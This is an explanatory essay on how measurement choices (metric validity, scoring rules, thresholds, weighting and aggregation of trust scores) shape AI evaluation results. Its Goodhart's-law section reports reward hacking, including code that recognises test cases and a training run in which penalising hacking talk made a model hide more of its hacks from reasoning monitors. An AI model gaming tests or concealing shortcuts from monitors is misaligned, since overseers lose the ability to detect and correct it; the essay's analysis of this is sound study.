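Uncertainty Quantification 360 is still at version 0.2, and PyPI's *UQ360* page lists support only for Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023. People who need uncertainty estimates for neural networks can use newer libraries, such as the one described in Cloudsmith's *torch-uncertainty* listing. A programmer could also write code for calibration error and the Brier score from scratch, since the formulas are short, but someone would then have to check the new code against the old.

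## The choices behind a number

In the US healthcare system, software helps pick the patients who would benefit most from extra support with complex health problems. Many of these programs predict the cost of each patient's care and treat high costs as a sign of great need. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the predictions may be accurate, but people who struggle to get medical care cost less than equally ill people who don't, so the software tends not to select them. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one such program and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average.

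The mistake was the decision to measure need by cost, which came before any arithmetic. People who run technical tests make similar decisions when they choose the property to measure, the metric, the groups to compare, the data, the scoring rule, the threshold and which results to publish.

### Whether a metric captures the concept

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the care programs to explain construct validity, the degree to which a metric captures the concept it is said to measure. Social scientists infer many things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, from things they can, such as test answers or income. Every such inference rests on assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach argue that much of the harm blamed on biased software comes from a mismatch between a concept and the metric used to measure it.

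They divide construct validity into seven aspects, which work as a list of checks:

| Aspect | What to ask | Using cost to measure need for care |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the figures look plausible? | Yes, since ill people tend to cost more |
| Content validity | Does the metric cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, because cost also reflects access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with well-tested measures of the same concept? | Someone could compare it with doctors' assessments of need |
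| Discriminant validity | Does it track other things more than it should? | It is tied to race in a way that differences in health can't explain |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in the calculation? | Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have reason to believe about the concept? | Someone could check whether it shows greater need in places with worse health |
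| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients miss out on extra support |

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem, because it only compares predicted costs with actual costs.

Construct validity is a matter of degree, and some of the checks for it can mislead. COMPAS scores, for instance, would probably be similar to those from other programs that also use arrests as proof of crime, but all of these programs would miss crimes that never led to an arrest and count arrests of innocent people. Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS measured reoffending by rearrests, so ProPublica's figures and the company's share this weakness.

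A metric also has to be reliable, which means giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model of pupils' progress scored his effectiveness at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Few teachers change that much in a year, so the scores probably reflected something other than his effectiveness.

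Jacobs and Wallach also argue that the long dispute over fairness metrics often reflects different ideas of what fairness is, even when it seems to be about formulas. Two people who agree that fairness means giving equally qualified applicants the same chance can have a technical discussion about how to measure qualifications. But if one person instead thinks fairness means equal approval rates, they disagree about values, and no technical discussion will settle the matter. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly, because a mathematical debate excludes many of the people the software affects. The dispute over COMPAS fits this account well.

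### Concepts that nobody has defined

Language models make the problem harder, because developers want to know whether a model is honest, safe or good at reasoning, and none of these has an agreed definition. In *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should borrow the methods social scientists use to measure such concepts.

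Their framework has four levels, which Wallach and colleagues' earlier version of the paper (2024) calls the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instrument and the measurements. For honesty in a chatbot, the background concept is everything people mean by honesty, including not lying, not misleading and admitting ignorance. Researchers might systematize this into a narrower definition, such as never stating as fact something the chatbot has information against. The instrument could be 500 questions with instructions for marking the answers, and the marks would be the measurements.

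Wallach and colleagues think machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. For example, a researcher might write 500 questions and call them an honesty test without saying which part of honesty they cover. If the researcher wrote down a definition first, other people could object to it before the test was built. A lawyer or a patient can't easily criticise a marking script, but either could point out that the definition above allows a chatbot to mislead people with true statements.

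*Measuring what Matters* (2025), the largest check of existing practice, reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A team of 29 experts screened the proceedings, then recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used and how it was scored. They found weaknesses in all three. Only 16% of the articles used statistical tests to compare models, so in most cases readers couldn't tell whether a small lead was more than luck. The review includes a checklist for benchmark developers.

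A review of published articles can show that authors gave no evidence of a benchmark's validity, but the benchmark may still be valid. Testing whether it is requires data on how models score. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses such data for 56 benchmarks, adapting the checks for convergent and discriminant validity. If two tests of reasoning rank models very differently, for example, at least one is probably measuring something besides reasoning.

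The marking needs checking too, since developers often have one language model grade another's answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these automated judges. A judge that gave longer answers higher marks, for instance, would be consistent but still mislead people who relied on its marks.

### Dates, groups and thresholds

Even a well-chosen metric depends on the records that go into it. The UK's Universal Credit system calculated claimants' monthly income by adding up their wages over a month that began when they made their claim. Jacobs and Wallach describe Human Rights Watch's finding that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits they needed. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start date a few days and checking whether the calculated income changed.

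The choice of groups can hide a problem completely. Suppose an employer's software shortlists these applicants:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Women | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The software shortlists half the men and half the women, and half the younger and half the older applicants. An engineer who compared the sexes and then the age groups would find no gap in either case. Yet older women are less than half as likely as older men to be shortlisted. Checking every combination of groups would reveal this, but some would contain too few people to give meaningful figures. Someone has to decide which comparisons matter enough to justify collecting more data.

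A threshold turns a measurement into a decision, and it usually reflects a view about which mistakes are worse. Imagine a hospital whose software estimates the chance that a patient has cancer. If the chance is p, a biopsy is worthwhile when p × (harm of a missed cancer) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a needless biopsy). Rearranging gives:

threshold = harm of a needless biopsy ÷ (harm of a needless biopsy + harm of a missed cancer)

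A hospital that considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy should set its biopsy threshold at 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. One that considers it nine times as bad should set it at 10%. A patient with a 7% chance of cancer would get a biopsy at the first hospital but not at the second, though both use the same software with equal accuracy. Researchers can measure how often biopsies cause complications and how much a late diagnosis shortens people's lives, but those measurements don't determine how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one more cancer.

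Setting a pass mark for a whole system involves the same kind of judgement, though people rarely spell out the harms. The four-fifths rule in US hiring, for instance, treats a selection-rate ratio of 0.79 as a warning and one of 0.81 as acceptable. In a small group of applicants, a single hiring decision could make that difference. A fixed threshold still helps regulators, who have to treat employers alike, but it is a convention about how much inequality calls for an explanation.

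### How a scoring rule changes the result

A test from November 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule alone. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers wanted to know how reliably the models can do simple things, and they define reliability as consistently producing correct answers.

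Each model answered each question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. For each question, the stricter score takes the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right, then multiplies those chances across the four questions in a family.

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times and gets only one answer wrong, on the fourth question. It has 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%. If four of the six answers to the fourth question are drawn at random, the chance that all four are right is 2 in 6, because the wrong answer must be one of the two left out. The chance is 1 for each of the other three questions, so the family scores 33%.

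The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% under the stricter rule. The effect on weaker models was far greater. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. If a buyer wanted a score of at least 90%, the choice of rule would determine how many models qualified:

| Scoring rule | Highest score | Lowest score | Models at 90% or more |
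|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers in a family is right | 100% | 98.5% | 18 |
| A single answer is right | 97.8% | 68.7% | 12 |
| All four answers to one question are right | 97.5% | 52.6% | 9 |
| All 16 answers in a family are right | 92.4% | 18.6% | 1 |

Even the one model that passes the strictest test might not deserve to, because its score has a margin of error of 4.3 points.

None of these rules suits every purpose. Someone who asks for ideas and discards the bad ones may need only one good answer in 16. A company that lets a model process invoices without supervision needs it to be right every time, so a single-try score would make the model look safer than it is. The strictest rule exaggerates in one way, because it treats a family with one wrong answer much like a family with ten.

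Kelly and colleagues made other choices that affect the scores. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and they wanted the failures to look absurd to a human reader. The results therefore probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. They also counted refusals as failures, because they think a model shouldn't refuse a harmless request. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of tries, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

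The score also depended on the model's settings. Under the strict rule, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 44.7% when it could reason at length before answering and 8.0% when its reasoning was set to the minimum. A customer who pays for the fastest setting could get a much less reliable product than they would expect from the headline figure.

For the human comparison, Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original question in each family, without calculators or other tools. On the questions that made it into the final test, they were right 90.8% of the time, slightly less often than the twelve best models were on single tries across the full set. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so the study didn't measure how people would do under the strict rule. It shows that the models are unreliable by the standard an automated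 system should meet, but not that they are less reliable than people.

### What people need from the toolkits

Most organisations take their metrics from toolkits, so their engineers have to make these choices with whatever guidance the toolkit offers. In 2021 Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, and used a focus group, interviews and a survey to find out what practitioners needed. They found several gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners wanted from them.

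For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Wesley Deng and colleagues watched practitioners try out toolkits while thinking aloud, then ran a survey to see whether others had similar experiences. Practitioners had difficulty running the code, and they also needed help relating general metrics to their own products and explaining the issues to colleagues without technical training. This last gap is serious because those colleagues may be the ones who know which mistakes hurt customers most.

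In *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023), Richmond Wong, Michael Madaio and Nick Merrill analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics. Many recommended involving people outside the technical team, but they mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual engineers and gave little advice on dealing with power inside an organisation. An engineer who found a large gap between two groups might therefore not know how to persuade a manager to delay the launch.

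These studies predate today's AI agents, and some of the toolkits have changed since, but the emphasis on technical work seems to have lasted, at least in research. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed conference papers up to 2025 and found that researchers often favoured technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions. They describe trustworthiness as a contested concept shaped by whoever has the power to define it. In a company, that person may be the engineer who accepts the toolkit's default metric.

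### When a measure becomes a target

A metric can be a good guide to a property until people start trying to improve the metric. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy in the 1970s. A metric usually rises and falls with the property it measures, but there are often ways to change one without changing the other. Someone with a reason to raise the score is likely to find the easiest way to do it, which may not improve the property.

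The simplest method is to publish only the favorable results, all of which could be accurate. Suppose an unfair model has a 30% chance of looking acceptable on any one metric. If the company tries five unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one looks acceptable is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a company can try many more than five. AI Fairness 360 offered 71 metrics in its first release.

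Developers can also train a model on a test's questions, either on purpose or because the questions have spread online. Kelly and colleagues try to prevent this by publishing only 112 of their 544 questions.

AI models can game measures without anyone intending it. Developers train many models by rewarding good results, and a model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that writes software might produce code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers often look for reward hacking by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

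Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

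A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If there were 100 hacks at the start, and hacks increased by the same 26% as the features associated with them, the model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Counting hacking terms would have shown a fall of 61%, and counting openly discussed hacks would have shown a fall of about 10%, even though the actual number of hacks had risen by 26%.

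Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, and the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The evidence comes from one small training run that wasn't part of any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Even so, it suggests that a model's reasoning remains useful for spotting shortcuts only as long as nobody trains the model to make that reasoning look good.

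Outsiders have started to measure this behaviour too. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that the security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for shortcuts on everyday tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash took shortcuts in 62.8% of trials and GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The gap is too wide to ignore when choosing between the two. But a public ranking gives developers a target, and a low rate will mean less if they train their models on tasks like Gray Swan's.

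### Choices that others can check

Defenders of technical tests can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that all assessments involve judgement. A test at least lets people write those judgements down, so critics can dispute a particular choice instead of an overall impression.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how well this can work. Kelly and colleagues publish their formulas, explain why they dropped each batch of questions and report how the scores would change if refusals and technical failures counted as correct. A reader who thinks neither should count against a model can see that Claude Fable 5.2 would rise from 73.7% to 76.9% and move up one place. The rest of the ranking would barely change, so this choice matters little. A reader who suspects that the automated judge marked good answers wrong can check an audit in which a model from another company questioned only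 3% of the answers marked wrong.

The reply is weaker when people don't realise they are making a choice. The people who measured need by cost could have documented every line of their code without noticing that calling cost "need" was the problem. Outsiders must also have the time and skill to read the documents. A patient who never got a place on a care programme may not know that a formula was used, and is unlikely to study it.

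Publishing a choice also does not show when the developer made it. A threshold of 20 points is less convincing if the company set it after measuring a gap of 18. Medical researchers deal with this by registering a trial's main outcome before they collect the data, and AI developers could do the same by publishing the metric, groups and threshold before they run the test. They could still report other results, but readers could tell which ones they had picked afterwards.

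## Combining many results into one score

An assessment may give a buyer separate figures for each system's accuracy, fairness, robustness and privacy, but the buyer still has to pick one product. The choice is easy if one system is better on every figure. Usually each is better at something, so someone has to decide how much of a lead in fairness would make up for a gap in robustness. Combining several measurements into one score or ranking is called aggregation, and every method of doing it includes such a decision.

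### Why people want one figure

Governments have debated combining results into one score for longer than AI developers have. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, covers scores that rank countries on matters such as technology or competitiveness. The public finds one score easier to interpret than a long list, and decision-makers can use it to compare performance and follow progress. The handbook describes a dispute between "aggregators", who value a single score because it gets the attention of the press and policymakers, and "non-aggregators", who would publish only the separate indicators because they consider the weights arbitrary. It also warns that a composite can disguise serious failings and leave out whatever is hard to measure.

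Regulators also use a single score because they need a rule they can apply to everyone. Canada's impact assessment, for example, reduces dozens of answers to one percentage, which determines a department's duties.

Companies also want a score to give their customers. Cirne and Calambur (2024), at the business software company Workday, propose one in *Fostering Trust and Quantifying Value of AI and ML*. They multiply each of a system's results by a weight and add up the products. Crashes and wrong answers have negative weights, while a safeguard such as a report on the training data counts as 1 if it exists and 0 if it doesn't. Their invented example scores 0.635557, which is far more precise than hand-picked weights can justify. They also hope such results will help people develop "a positive sentiment" towards adopting these products, but a vendor that chooses the weights for its own score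 could increase users' trust without making the product more trustworthy.

De, Panchanan and Gudipudi (2022), in *ComplAI*, describe a similar "AI Trust Factor" that companies can use to rank and choose between their own models. It is a weighted sum of scores for explainability, robustness, fairness, performance and resistance to changes in the data. The company's own experts usually set the weights. Before a model goes into use, the software also checks its separate scores against thresholds. This check is sensible because a model that fails on fairness could otherwise make up for it with high scores elsewhere.

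### How the weights pick the winner

*DecodingTrust* (2023) covers eight characteristics of language models, with a focus on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. TrustLLM, as *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes it, sets out principles for eight dimensions and tests 16 models on six of them, using more than 30 datasets. Any total built from TrustLLM's results gives zero weight to the two untested dimensions, transparency and accountability. Both sets of test results are, in the words of *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), snapshots "at a single point in time".

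*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) reproduces the DecodingTrust results for eight models. Results for three of these models follow, with higher scores being better. The models date from 2023, but the arithmetic works the same way for newer ones.

| Characteristic | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (avoiding offensive text) | 41.0 | 47.0 | 80.0 |
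| Stereotype bias | 77.0 | 87.0 | 97.6 |
| Robustness to deliberate attacks | 64.0 | 56.7 | 51.0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 87.6 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 77.9 | 81.3 | 55.5 |
| Privacy | 66.1 | 70.1 | 97.4 |
| Machine ethics | 76.6 | 86.4 | 40.6 |
| Fairness | 63.7 | 77.6 | 100.0 |

The usual way to combine such results is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × result), where the weights add up to 1

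Suppose a buyer cares most about robustness and gives each of its three rows a weight of 20%, leaving 8% for each of the other five. GPT-4's score is then 0.20 × (64.0 + 87.6 + 77.9) + 0.08 × (41.0 + 77.0 + 66.1 + 76.6 + 63.7), which is 45.9 + 26.0, or 71.9. Different weights give different winners:

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each kind of robustness, 8% for the rest | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
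| 30% for toxicity, 10% for the rest | 63.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 |
| 12.5% for everything | 69.2 | 72.5 | 74.7 |

Steinle's eight equal weights of 13% add up to 104%, so the published scores are too high (Llama-2's is 77.7, for example). The last row of the table gives the corrected scores, and the order of the models stays the same.

GPT-3.5 doesn't come first with any of these weights, but it would with others. Suppose the buyer splits part of the weight evenly among the three kinds of robustness and the rest evenly among the other five characteristics. Llama-2 comes first if robustness gets less than about 49% of the weight, GPT-3.5 if it gets between 49% and 59%, and GPT-4 if it gets more. It would be very hard to show that robustness deserves 60% rather than 55%, so someone selling any of the three models could choose reasonable-looking weights that put it first.

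The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", however people arrive at them. It also points out that people think of weights as measures of importance, when in a weighted sum they work as exchange rates. If toxicity has a weight of 30% and privacy 10%, a model can lose almost three points on privacy for every point it gains on toxicity and still raise its overall score. Someone who agrees that toxicity matters most might not accept that trade.

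Weights matter less when the results mostly agree. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on long financial tasks by a plain average of nine metrics. Dropping any one metric made at most one pair of models swap places, and the top three never changed. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) tests trust scores for ten "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) under 100 random sets of weights. The scores varied little for skills that did well on everything, but at least two and a half times as much for skills with mixed results, such as one that behaved well but came from a doubtful source.

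This kind of test is quick, and anyone who publishes a combined score should include one. If the ranking holds under most reasonable weights, there is little point in arguing about the weights. If it doesn't, as with the three models above, the published order mainly reflects the publisher's priorities.

### Why equal weights aren't neutral

Many publishers take a plain average to avoid choosing weights, but equal weighting is also a choice, and its result depends on how the list is divided. Three of DecodingTrust's eight characteristics concern robustness, so a plain average gives robustness 37.5% of the weight and privacy 12.5%. Another way to weight equally is to average the three kinds of robustness first and then give each of the six resulting headings a sixth of the weight. This would raise Llama-2 from 74.7 to 79.4 and lower GPT-4 from 69.2 to 66.8, more than doubling the gap between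 them.

The combined score also depends on the scale used for each characteristic. Steinle separately reports that plain averaging gives Llama-2 a score of 71.5 rather than the 74.7 above, probably because the results were first rescaled so that the worst of the eight models got 0 on each characteristic and the best got 100. Rescaling the DecodingTrust figures this way gives Llama-2 71.4, and rescaling the TrustLLM figures gives GPT-4 exactly the 80.6 that Steinle reports.

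Stretching makes sense when results come in different units, such as seconds and percentages, but it changes how much each difference counts. On robustness to attacks, the eight models' scores ranged only from 44 to 64, so stretching would multiply every gap by five. With the robustness-heavy weights, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 would grow from 0.1 points to 6.4. GPT-4's 63.7 for fairness would become 0 because it was the lowest of the eight. Stretched scores also depend on which models are in the comparison, so adding a very bad model can raise the scores of all the others.

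### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a system scores 95 for accuracy, 95 for privacy and 20 for fairness. The average is 70, the same as for a system that scores 70 on all three. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell a system that is mediocre at everything from one that treats some people very badly.

One remedy is the geometric mean. For three scores, this is the cube root of their product:

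geometric mean = (95 × 95 × 20)^(1/3) = 56.5

Under the geometric mean, the system that scores 70 on everything still gets 70, so it now comes out well ahead. The geometric mean also gives developers more reason to fix the worst problem. Raising fairness from 20 to 30 adds about eight points to the geometric mean but only about three to the ordinary average. If any score is 0, the geometric mean is 0. Using it with equal weights on the DecodingTrust results shrinks Llama-2's lead over GPT-3.5 from 2.3 points to about 0.1, mainly because Llama-2 scored only 40.6 on machine ethics.

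Plain averages remain common in research. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrustGen, a newer benchmark whose team includes the lead author of TrustLLM. TrustGen still ranks models by their average score. Llama-3.2-90B-V, which handles both images and text, averages 47.33, the lowest of the ten models of its type. That average doesn't show that the model scored 82.91 for privacy and 1.96 for ethics. The geometric mean of all its scores is 27.8. A score as low as 1.96 could mean terrible judgement or a fault in the test, so anyone who noticed it would want to read the model's answers.

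An average can also hide mistakes that are easy to see in the separate scores. In the same study, 16 of the 19 language models have the same score for fairness as for privacy, to two decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error. It affects Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o but not o1-mini. These are the top three models, and their averages are within 0.11 points of one another, so an error of a single point in one of the seven scores would be enough to change which model comes first.

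Some developers keep the weighted sum but add a cap. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on ten criteria, such as following the user's instructions, choosing the right tools and resisting attacks. Security has a weight of only 8%, so without a cap, an agent that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 92. *AgentAudit* prevents this by capping the total at 30 if the score for security, faithfulness to tool output or consistent execution is 29.9 or lower.

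The cap does catch the worst cases, but it makes the total drop sharply when the security score falls below 30. If every other score is 100, an agent with 30 for security gets a total of 94.4, and one with 29.9 gets 30. The cap also doesn't apply to the other seven aspects, so an agent whose safety reasoning had broken down completely would lose the 10 points for alignment and could still get 90.

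Nag and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet calibrated their weights against evidence. In their trial on nine tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.6. One of the five models they tested was also the judge for all five, which is another reason to treat the exact figures with caution.

The strictest approach is to use the lowest score as the total. De and colleagues do this when measuring fairness, giving a model the score it gets for the group it treats worst. This suits cases where nothing can make up for a failure, but it discards a lot of information. Two systems that both score 20 on their weakest point would tie even if one was excellent at everything else.

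### Comparing systems without weights

Pareto comparison uses no weights. It rejects a model only if another model is at least as good on every characteristic and better on at least one. Nobody has to decide how much robustness a gain in privacy is worth, and almost any buyer would agree with the rejections.

The drawback of Pareto comparison is that it rejects few models. Of the eight DecodingTrust models, it rejected only Alpaca, which was worse than another model on every characteristic. Llama-2 beat RedPajama on six of the eight characteristics, including toxicity (80 to 18), and tied with it on fairness. RedPajama still remained because it scored three points higher on handling misleading examples. On TrustLLM, 11 of 21 models remained when Steinle first averaged the detailed results under each characteristic. When Steinle used Pareto comparison for the detailed results too, all 21 remained.

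Another idea is to let each metric vote. Model A beats model B if more metrics rank A higher. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this can go wrong, using results from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For formal logic, three metrics ranked three models as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
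| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A majority vote across the three measures therefore produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's rank across the metrics removes the circles, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are compared. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama-2. Llama-2 was the least accurate model in the comparison. It was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed and reversed the order of the two. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

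The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. Applied to AI, the theorem concerns rules that turn several metrics' rankings of three or more models into an overall ranking. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the metrics' rankings are.
- If every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single metric always gets its way.
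- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics rank those two.

The theorem covers rules that use only the order of the models. A weighted sum also uses the size of the gaps between their scores, so it can avoid the problem, but then somebody has to decide that a point on one scale is comparable to a point on another.

Gordienko and colleagues focus on when voting works. It always produces a consistent ranking if the metrics are "single-peaked". This means that the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks models highest at one point and lower the further they are from it in either direction. This was true in all 57 subjects for about 41% of the combinations of models and metrics they tested. Their examples involve accuracy and efficiency, and metrics for fairness or privacy might be single-peaked more often or less often. But publishers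 could run the same check before they announce a ranking.

### Sampling many sets of weights

Steinle's own proposal, preference sampling, is for buyers who have only a rough idea of their priorities. The software draws a random set of weights that add up to 1, calculates each model's weighted sum and records which model ranks first. It repeats this thousands of times, and a model's final score is the percentage of draws in which it ranked first.

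A buyer with no particular priorities can make all sets of weights equally likely. One who cares more about privacy can set the software to favour it slightly or strongly. On the TrustLLM results, GPT-4 won 44.8% of draws when no characteristic was favoured. When the average weight of privacy was raised from 17% to 29%, a Llama-2 model won the most draws, with 44.0%. It won 99.3% of draws when privacy's average weight was 67%.

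In the DecodingTrust results, Llama-2 won 99.3% of the draws that favoured privacy and fairness, 66.7% of those that favoured robustness and fairness, and only 50.7% of those that favoured robustness and privacy. (These are the figures in Steinle's table; the text of the paper swaps the last two.) Unlike a plain average, these results show a buyer who wants both robustness and privacy that the choice is close and that it's worth thinking harder about which matters more.

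Llama-2's score of 50.7% means only that it beat the seven other models under about half the sets of weights. It doesn't mean that Llama-2 is half trustworthy or has a 50.7% chance of being safe. The eight scores would add up to 100% even if every model were dangerous.

The method can also give 0% to a model that many buyers would prefer. Suppose model A scores 90 for robustness and 40 for privacy, model C scores 40 and 90, and model B scores 62 for both. If robustness has a weight of w and privacy has a weight of 1 − w, A's total is 40 + 50w and C's is 90 − 50w. At least one of these is always 65 or more, so B never has the highest total. If all weights are equally likely, A and C get 50% each and B gets 0%. Yet a hospital that can't accept a 40 for either property should choose B. B also has the highest geometric mean, at 62 compared with 60 for A and C.

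This happened on TrustLLM, where Baidu's Ernie had the second-highest average of the 21 models but won 0.0% of draws. Open Assistant ranked 17th by average but won 9.8% because it had the highest fairness score. Steinle had also used sampling to combine the detailed results under each characteristic, so a model that was often a close second could lose out at both stages. Steinle acknowledges that the method may discourage developers from building such models.

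A model's score can also change when a new competitor arrives. If someone released a model that scored 91 for robustness and 41 for privacy, it would win in every case where A now wins, and A's score would drop from 50% to 0% even though A had not changed. This is reasonable for a buyer choosing from a shortlist, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate, because a company could lose its certificate when a rival improved.

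According to Steinle, one strength of sampling is that it leaves fewer models to choose from. Even after as many as 100 million draws, only five of the 21 TrustLLM models had ever won one, and only four of the seven DecodingTrust models left after Pareto comparison had. Steinle argues that the others shouldn't count as trustworthy, since hardly any set of preferences would favour them. That goes too far, as model B shows. Preference sampling is more useful for finding out how much a choice depends on the buyer's priorities.

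### Scoring a map of the system

All these methods start from test results. Papademas and colleagues instead start from a map of how a system's parts depend on one another, and score each part with PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms for ranking web pages.

PageRank treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. A page scores higher the more often a person would land on it by clicking random links 85% of the time and otherwise jumping to a random page on the web. Spammers can exploit this by creating thousands of pages that link to each other. TrustRank makes that harder by limiting the random jumps to "seed" pages that people have checked, so a page scores well only if a chain of links leads to it from a seed.

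In the map of an AI system, some points are aspects of the requirements in ALTAI, such as accuracy, and the others are components of the system. A link means that one point relies on another. If accuracy relies on the training data, for example, there is a link from accuracy to the training data. The algorithm then repeats this calculation for every point until the scores settle:

trust in p = (1 − d) × seed value of p + d × sum of (trust in q ÷ number of links leaving q), over every point q that links to p

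The seed value is 1 for trusted points and 0 for the rest. The damping factor, d, is usually 0.85. For PageRank, every point's seed value is 1 divided by the number of points.

Suppose aspect A1 links to components M1 and M2, and aspect A2 links only to M2. If the assessor trusts A1, A1 gets 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 and passes on 85% of this, split equally between M1 and M2, so each gets 0.064. Dividing by the total, so that the scores add up to 1, gives A1 a score of 0.54 and each component 0.23. If the assessor trusts A2 instead, M2 gets 0.46 and M1 gets 0, because A2 does not link to M1. M1's score drops from 0.23 to 0 even though M1 has not changed and the assessor has learned nothing new about it. Papademas and colleagues' written procedure divides by the total in every round, which would change the 0.23 but not the 0.

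The same thing happens in the paper's own example, which concerns technical robustness and safety. It has four aspects and 13 components. These are the scores for three of the components:

| Component | PageRank | TrustRank, trusting accuracy and reliability | TrustRank, trusting the fallback plan and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M7 | 0.2041 | 0.1570 | 0.1095 |
| M12 | 0.0237 | 0.0523 | 0 |
| M13 | 0.3380 | 0.1858 | 0.0930 |

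When the fallback plan replaces accuracy as a trusted aspect, M12's score falls from 0.0523 to 0, apparently because M12 can receive trust only through accuracy. The highest-scoring component also changes from M13 to M7.

The components are hypothetical. The calculation uses no test results, so the method can't distinguish a good system from a bad one with the same map. If M12 were a real component, it would get the same score whether it failed every test or passed them all. Because the scores always add up to 1, they also wouldn't change if every part of the system became twice as reliable.

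In a second example, about transparency, the published score of 0 for communication also looks wrong. Communication is one of the trusted aspects, and the formula gives every trusted aspect a positive score. The other scores in that column add up to 0.74, so the missing 0.26 probably belongs to communication.

Papademas and colleagues call their approach "less subjective" than self-assessment. The arithmetic is less subjective, since anyone with the same map and seeds will get the same scores. But the assessor draws every link in the map of an AI system, whereas millions of people create the links on the web, and each of those is weak evidence that somebody found a page useful. A company that wanted a higher score for one component could add links to it or mark as trusted an aspect that leads to it. The direction of the links also affects the scores. Papademas and colleagues point out that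 components tend to score higher when the links run from requirements to components, and requirements score higher when the links run the other way.

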